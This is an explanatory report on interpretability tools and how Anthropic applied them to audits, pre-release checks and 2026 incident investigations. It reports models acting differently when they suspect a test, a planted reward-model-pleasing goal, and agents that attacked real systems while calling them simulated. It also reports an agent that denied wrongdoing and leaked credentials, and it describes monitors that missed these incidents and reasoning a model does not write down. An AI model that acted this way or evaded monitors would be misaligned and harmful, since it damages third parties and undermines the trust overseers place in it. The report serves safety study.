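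2. Write a prompt for the oracle with a placeholder for each saved activation, the number of the layer it came from, and a question in ordinary English.
3. Add each activation to the oracle's residual stream at its placeholder, in the first layer, and let the oracle write an answer.

Training requires questions with known answers. Some came from conversations in which an instruction told the model how to behave, for instance like a pirate. A model that could see the instruction wrote the answers to these. Others came from seven ordinary classification tasks, reworded as yes-or-no questions. The rest asked for the words just before or after the token that the activation came from. These are easy to produce in bulk because any text already contains the answers.

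The researchers then tried the oracles on four audits of models with planted secrets or faults. In one, the model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The team gave the oracle the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and asked for the word. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in three of the four audits, although they had been trained only on the models from before the secrets were planted. The exception was an audit in which prompting alone could get the model to reveal its secret.

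An oracle this capable can also add conclusions that the model did not reach. If a model has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has not drawn that conclusion, the oracle might draw it and attribute it to the model. A probe can make the same mistake, as in the toy transformer, but an oracle can combine far more information.

An outside test, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found signs of this. An oracle did fairly well at explaining why a reasoning model had changed course, but a follow-up experiment suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the token it was reading. On topics that Chinese models censor, its answers came mainly from its own training. When a model was given a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about. It did better on narrower tasks, such as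 detecting slight steering before the text showed any effect. A simple control is to ask the same question without the activation. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the activation.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

The question can also give an oracle a hint. If researchers ask whether a model identifies its user as a Russian speaker, the oracle can answer "yes" from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question in their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from those passages alone. The text takes the place of the short list of active features in a sparse autoencoder.

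The measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average of all activations. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

In a made-up example, the text is a classical Arabic poem, its activation is [0.6, 0.8], and the average is [0.3, 0.4]. Returning the average gives a squared error of 0.25.

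| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem | [0.4, 0.5] | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| A poem in Arabic | [0.5, 0.6] | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| A poem in Arabic by al-Mutanabbi | [0.5, 0.7] | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Training has two stages. Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

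The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write them. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions through ordinary training. A penalty helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

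The two copies could develop a private code, so a good score does not guarantee that the descriptions mean what they seem to. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. To test the finished NLAs for such a code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning. The writing still got steadily worse during training.

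The team also checked the descriptions on five tasks where it knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the text implies. Results improved with training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. These tests show that training helps, but they provide little evidence about whether the method is needed, because a model that could read the text would do well on all five.

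### False details and how to catch them

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, and longer training did not make these less frequent. For a line of verse about a rabbit, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary texts, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

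The false name in the Arabic example shows how training can allow this. Naming the wrong classical poet moves the reconstruction closer to the right answer, so the description earns a higher reward than one that is true but vaguer. Similarly, when the team deleted claims one at a time, deleting a false claim on the right subject hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, though deleting true claims hurt most. The differences were too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. Repetition is a better guide, since claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true.

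All of these checks compare a description with the text. But an auditor mostly wants to know about things that are not in the text, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. The researchers used two kinds of indirect evidence to check claims about those things.

One test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The team told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. Odd answers became more common, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it on the public version of the model. In a similar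 test with a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

The other is to change something that should affect the model's belief and see whether the descriptions change with it. When the team steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from evaluation awareness, the share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a test rose or fell as expected. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the share. These results support using the figures to compare tests, but the figures don't measure how strongly a model believes something. They also depend on which tokens the researchers sample. In a blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.6's own writing did.

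### An audit without the training data

Anthropic's earlier auditing agents had found the model's goal of pleasing reward models only with help from the training data that instilled it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated that audit on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original contest. To succeed, the auditor's report had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not just name the habits.

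According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and read that this was a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

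This is some of the better evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what conversation misses, but the setting favoured the NLA in a few ways. The researchers built it from the planted model itself, as a company could do with its own product, so its weights contained the planted knowledge from the start. They read the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model flaws. NLAs at a later layer did not mention those flaws, and a real auditor would not know which layer to read. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to count evidence from inside the model in full, after finding that the old rules undervalued it.

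The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because they found the invented documents there almost immediately. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. The win rates are not comparable with those in *AuditBench*, which used different models and allowed ten guesses.

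Compute limits how much an auditor can read. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. That is about 580 chip-hours for a single layer, compared with the 3,800 that Anthropic's team had estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on a smaller model. Reading takes more compute than training, because the NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation. The team considers it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

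### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that takes much less compute, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It builds on the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into words as if it were the last layer's. The logit lens works near the end of a model, but earlier layers represent things along different directions, so the words are often meaningless. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how each layer affects the final one.

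The researchers ran a thousand short texts through the model. For every token, they computed how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ would change the final residual stream, both at that token and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over all the tokens and texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

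The averaging separates what a direction generally leads a model to say from what it does in one particular sentence. Suppose researchers raise one direction by 1 in four texts and measure the effect on the scores of two words:

| Text about | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A web in the attic | 1.2 | 0 |
| Counting an animal's legs | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| A Halloween costume | 1.0 | 0 |
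| A comic-book hero | 1.4 | 0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Judged by the second text alone, the direction seems to stand for "eight". The average correctly favours "spider".

Once they have the table for a layer, researchers can read any activation there in three steps. They multiply the activation by the table, rescale the result, and apply the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

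$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Sorting the scores gives a list of words, such as "spider", "web" and "legs". In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lists are mostly noise. In the middle layers, they often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, and in the last few layers, they show the next word. On tests with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than the logit lens did.

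In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version developed by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey through its fellows programme. Some tokens give very noisy rates of change, which distort a plain average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readings. It also uses the R-lens's method of tracing effects back through the network and filters out spurious words. It still produces one table per layer, and on the team's tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

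### What the J-space does

Each word in the vocabulary has its own lens direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that can be written as a sum of up to about 25 of these directions. This part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and they tested whether it matters more than its size suggests.

To test whether Sonnet 4.5 could report its thoughts, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was high on the list of words read from its activations. When the researchers swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one, the model said it had thought of rugby.

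To test the model's control over its activations, researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" topped the list in several layers, though the copied text did not change. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling it to concentrate on it, but more often than giving no instruction.

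One test of reasoning used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list contained "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps also took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used "spider" to reach the answer, and that the swap didn't work merely because the representation of "spider" also contained "8".

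To find out whether the J-space was special, the team represented concepts by other means, split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and exchanged each part separately:

| What the team exchanged | New concept among the five likeliest reports | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
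| The rest | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space held only about 6 to 15 per cent of each representation's variation. When the researchers stopped the part outside the J-space from re-entering it in later layers, that part's effect on two-step answers fell from 28 to 6 per cent. The reporting result follows partly from the method, because the researchers defined the lens by its effect on the words a model says. The reasoning result is stronger evidence, since the model never says the intermediate word.

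Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. This changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model also broke lines at the right width while no number appeared in the lists, and counts appeared only when a question called for them.

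The team also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

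If a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it behaves. The team interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with honest and ethical reflections. On a test where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. On another test of deception, removing the directions for such words undid only part of the gain.

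In the model trained to please reward models, the lens also showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of replies, even when the question was arithmetic, such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal, and the logit lens did not find them. The researchers knew to look for these two words, but an auditor would have to notice them among "chat", "assistant" and other ordinary words.

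### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace theory of the human brain, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised systems at once. The comparison concerns access, meaning whether a system can report and reason with information, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They also list differences, including that a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass through its layers, while the theory treats such loops as central in the brain.

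In one experiment, the team removed part of the J-space, and several Claude models then described their own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. Their descriptions of how another person might feel on opening a long-awaited letter changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the change is not evidence that the models have experiences.

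Anthropic invited outside comment on the paper, including from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), is based on several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and Anthropic's team changed its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

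### What the easier methods give up

The new methods are much easier to use than the older ones, but each can mislead in its own way:

| Method | What a researcher gets | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features for each token | Training the dictionary and interpreting its features | Missing or split features |
| Attribution graph | A map of influences for one prompt | Hours of reading and testing | Unexplained errors and steps the model may not take |
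| Activation oracle | An answer to a chosen question | Writing an answer each time | Guesses based on the question or the oracle's own knowledge |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short passages, with no question needed | About 500 tokens per activation | False details |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single tokens | One multiplication per layer | No sign of how the words fit together |

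A sparse autoencoder analyzes an activation with simple arithmetic that anyone can inspect. An oracle or an NLA uses a whole language model, so nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. The lens avoids that problem, but it can represent only concepts that fit in one token. For example, "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words.

The larger loss is that the lens does not show how the model computes its answer. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. It did not show how the model added 4 and 17, the kind of detail that the attribution graph for 36 + 59 had supplied. The list of numbers may be enough for an auditor who only needs to know what a model has concluded, but the auditor cannot use it to explain why the model reached a wrong conclusion or to predict when it will do so again.

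The easier methods may also share a weakness in detecting harmful behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful habit could run without the J-space, as line-breaking does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about NLAs, that a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put that trigger into words, even where mechanistic methods can detect it.

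## Interpretability in Claude's release checks and incident investigations, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic also uses interpretability on the models it sells. With each new Claude model, it publishes a system card, a long report on how it tested the model before release. Since 2025, some of that testing has examined the model's activations. Examining activations can reveal a problem nobody suspected, confirm a suspected one, or explain one already observed. Anthropic's bet depends most on finding unsuspected problems, because the company cannot fix problems it doesn't know about.

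### Models that recognise a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far better than earlier Claude models at noticing when someone was testing it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. That made its good test results harder to trust.

Anthropic's researchers looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for signs that it recognized when it was being tested. They compared the model early and late in its training as an assistant, and found that features for fake or suspicious content had become more active on alignment tests. When they suppressed directions like these with steering and reran the tests, the model said less often that it was being tested, and in some tests it misbehaved more often.

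Part of the good safety score therefore seems to have depended on the model recognising the tests. Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 better aligned than its predecessors. Transformer reports that Anthropic's researchers did not consider the behaviour malicious, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching. Steering alone cannot show how large the effect was, because a feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice a scam or a manipulative user. Suppressing that feature could cause some misbehaviour by damaging the model's judgement.

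A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with when the model doesn't state it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short passage of text. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems. In real use the figure was under 1 per cent. The gap is more informative than either number, because an NLA that falsely reported suspicion would probably have done so in both settings. But SWE-bench problems are well known, and some of the gap may come from the model recognising familiar text.

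Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, did this even more. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share was higher in tests of whether the model would resist shutdown or misuse its independence, which matter most for safety.

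### Emotion concepts and misbehaviour

In April 2026 Anthropic also published a study of emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt particular emotions, and used its activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. They then steered the model along these directions in situations where it was known to misbehave, including a blackmail test run on an early version of the model and programming tasks that no honest solution could pass.

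Steering towards desperation increased blackmail and cheating, and steering towards calm reduced both. In some cases the steered model cheated more while its writing stayed composed, so a person reading the transcript would have had no warning. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

These are causal tests on a production model, so they are stronger evidence than a feature that is merely active during misbehaviour. They have the usual weakness of steering, and the directions are also broad. In Haiku 4.5, only one of several desperation features led to blackmail. People had already found the blackmail and the cheating through ordinary testing, so the study only explains known problems.

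### What decided the releases

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes this restriction to the model's ability to find security holes in almost any software. Its alignment results would not have stopped a release. In its risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but warned that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. Transformer reports that interpretability tools picked up signals of concealment and guilt while the model was breaking rules. These signals suggest that the model represented its actions as wrong, but they did not stop Anthropic from giving it to the selected organisations.

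In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser limits for approved organisations. Anthropic's pre-release assessment rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low, about the same as that of the earlier Opus 4.8.

Before that release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second version, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. After the incidents described below, Anthropic called removing the tasks a mistake that had probably contributed to the model being unusually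 misaligned. In its public account of the choice, Anthropic cites test scores and employees' experience but no interpretability results.

Interpretability plays a modest formal role in these decisions. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability investigations among the reasons to think a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The list also includes exercises with planted problems, tests of whether the model can sabotage work, and checks on whether its written reasoning is faithful. Anthropic uses the same structure in another report.

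Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that outputs from the latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. It nevertheless rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, citing monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. No published account shows that an interpretability finding delayed, restricted or stopped a Claude release.

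### Five incidents on real systems

In 2026, Claude models are known to have attacked real organisations during five cybersecurity tests. All five were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a secret. In four of them, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had left the connection open. In the fifth, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately given the models internet access.

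| Model | What it did | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | Anthropic's search of old transcripts, July |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company | The same search |
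| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and deleted user data | The same search |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine, after several failed attempts to abandon the task | Anthropic's preparation of transcripts for an outside investigator, August |
| Mythos 5, tested by UK AISI | Invented identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project | UK AISI's security monitoring, July |

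Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of past test transcripts, which numbered more than 141,000 according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

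UK AISI ran its exercise 122 times on several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute noticed the activity when its monitoring flagged a test machine connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within about an hour.

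None of these accounts mentions anyone monitoring the models' activations during the tests. The closest thing to such monitoring was Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests in its products. They may partly read activations, since Anthropic calls some of their output "probe classifier scores". But Anthropic and UK AISI had switched them off, as is standard in tests of hacking ability. When Anthropic later ran them on the first three transcripts, they fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. They would have stopped the exercise before it began, without detecting that anything had gone wrong with it.

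### What Mythos 5 believed

On 30 July Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

The new analysis concentrated on Mythos 5 and the malicious package. The model's written reasoning usually called the internet simulated, even as the evidence against this mounted. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the transcript on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The model was able to recognise the evidence but did not use that ability in the original run, where it clearly said the systems were real for about 1 per cent of its actions.

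The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package and let it continue from there. When the transcript contained signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

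Two further experiments suggest how the model kept going:

- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to have carried more weight than the instruction.
- Asked whether it might be causing real harm, the model admitted the possibility 13 per cent of the time. If the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, the figure was 27 per cent.

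Anthropic concluded that the model had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. All of these experiments involve rerunning the model and reading its output, which doesn't require access to its activations.

### What the activations added

Anthropic then applied two interpretability tools. One, the template lens (T-lens), measures how much an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, T-lens scores for words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly raised at 11.6 per cent of tokens, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text.

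The model referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text contained no hint of this. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe checkout page.

This could mean that the model had internally concluded that the page was real. But the page was Stripe's, so the activations could also reflect features of a real page without the model having drawn any conclusion from them. Anthropic reports a matched control for the T-lens but none for this count, so it is unclear how often the NLA would describe a simulation as real.

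The evidence that the model was making excuses is even weaker. The NLA gave a consistent signal of rationalisation in only 103 (4 per cent) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told the researchers that its actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" may only reflect what the model was openly doing, since it was writing an argument for carrying on.

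For the internal research model, the researchers did compare answers in which it carried on with answers in which it stopped. They asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA detected rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic does not say how many of these latter answers it checked. If it checked only the remaining 15, it would find no signs of rationalisation about half the time, even if the underlying rate were the same in both groups.

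Anthropic calls the interpretability results for Mythos 5 "inconclusive on their own" and says it puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. The analysis of the Opus 4.7 incident includes no interpretability results, and Anthropic has not yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth.

The tools also did not show where the behaviour came from. Anthropic examined its training data and found milder cases of biased reasoning, but no single cause. Its best lead came from a training experiment. A version trained from the same half-trained model as the released Mythos 5, but with more alignment tasks, had a median score for biased reasoning of 2 out of 10 on simulated tests, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model.

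### Whether an internal alarm would have helped

Anthropic ran a monitor, built mainly to catch sabotage, on the transcripts of the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1 per cent of actions in Mythos 5's transcript, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. This is a good reason to read activations, since a monitor that relies on what a model writes can repeat the model's mistakes, while an internal signal might not.

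A simpler remedy was to remove the written reasoning and show the monitor only the instructions, actions and results. When the researchers did this, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions. For the internal research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm. Nobody has reported running an NLA as a live alarm on such tests or measuring how often it would raise false alarms.

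In the earlier work on evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its recognition of a test, but in the incidents Mythos 5 used the idea of a test to excuse harm. Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag scenario as a simulation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. Sometimes it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors.

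The models were right this time, which makes the result hard to interpret. It still means that the rate at which a model suspects a test, such as 26 or 29 per cent, does not show whether the suspicion makes its behaviour better or worse.

### How much evidence there is for each use

The release checks, the incident investigations and the emotion study divide unevenly among the three uses:

| Use | Evidence | Strength |
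|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown problem | One partial case: how often Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so | Fairly good for comparing tests, poor as a measure of belief |
| Confirming a suspected problem | Four cases: Sonnet 4.5's dependence on recognising tests, concealment in Mythos Preview, unstated doubt in Mythos 5, and rationalisation in the internal research model | Causal for Sonnet 4.5, correlational for the others, and weak for the last two |
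| Explaining a known problem | One case: the effect of emotion directions on blackmail and cheating | Causal, with the usual limits of steering |

The case under "finding" is only partial because researchers already knew from Sonnet 4.5's own statements that Claude models could recognise tests. With the tools, they learned how much of this recognition the newer models left unsaid, which they could not have learned from the transcripts alone. None of the five incidents adds to the first row. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing, which included interpretability as well as behavioural tests, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

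The failure is weaker evidence against interpretability than it might seem, because Anthropic had never tested a model on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated and had no solution within its scope. A scan can only read the activations that a test produces, as Segerie had objected in 2023, so no tool would have been used to examine the model in that situation.

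### Outside checks

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and built the tools. In the incident analysis, it relied heavily on language models to grade the results, and it says its staff could not check every grade by hand. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The most useful outside check so far concerns behaviour. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes analyses that UK AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued its attack on the software project even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. In Anthropic's analysis of the malicious package, one plain statement was mostly enough to stop it. Both results may be right, since they come from different incidents, but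 UK AISI's is more worrying. Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack also showed that Mythos 5 was unusual. From one point in the transcript, it began the attack in 83 per cent of reruns, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

Some of Anthropic's reassurances about its own four incidents do not hold for the institute's. Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in those four. In UK AISI's test, iTnews reports, a Mythos 5 agent denied wrongdoing when someone spotted its malicious code, then replaced it with a new version and claimed to have fixed a mistake. Another deliberately leaked its own account details so that other agents could use them. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute said when it first reported the incident that it was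 not sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. That question concerns the model's internal state, and UK AISI had only the transcripts to answer it.

Outside access to the models has been uneven. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently for at least eight weeks. Anthropic says METR may question employees and read transcripts beyond those of the incidents, but does not mention access to activations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that UK AISI was left out of testing before Mythos 5.1's release in September, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute did test Mythos 5.2, as did METR and Frontier Design.

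## The change of priorities at Anthropic, 2026

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them. It now focuses more on research that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun work on describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

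Lindsey writes that the shift took place over the past year, and the team's publications fit this. Its large studies of 2025 traced circuits through Claude 3.5 Haiku, while those of 2026 mostly read out what an activation contains. Anthropic used one of the new tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method later, in May.

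Lindsey describes a change of emphasis, but the team kept decomposing models. Anthropic's May 2026 update covered which features steer a model's behaviour, and its June update covered a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### Catching what a model does not write

One of the team's new directions is monitoring for "unverbalized misalignment", meaning harmful aims or reasoning that a model acts on without writing them down. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, but Lindsey gives two signs that this is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

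The finding about Mythos 5.2 matters because the hardest problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning sets a rough limit on what it could plan without leaving a written trace. A model that can do only two steps of reasoning without writing them out has to write down a ten-step plan, and a monitor can read it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar concession the day after Lindsey's update, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He said that stronger models can do more reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought. He also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when told to. That control is a separate problem, because a model could use it to write something misleading, whereas silent reasoning only leaves things out.

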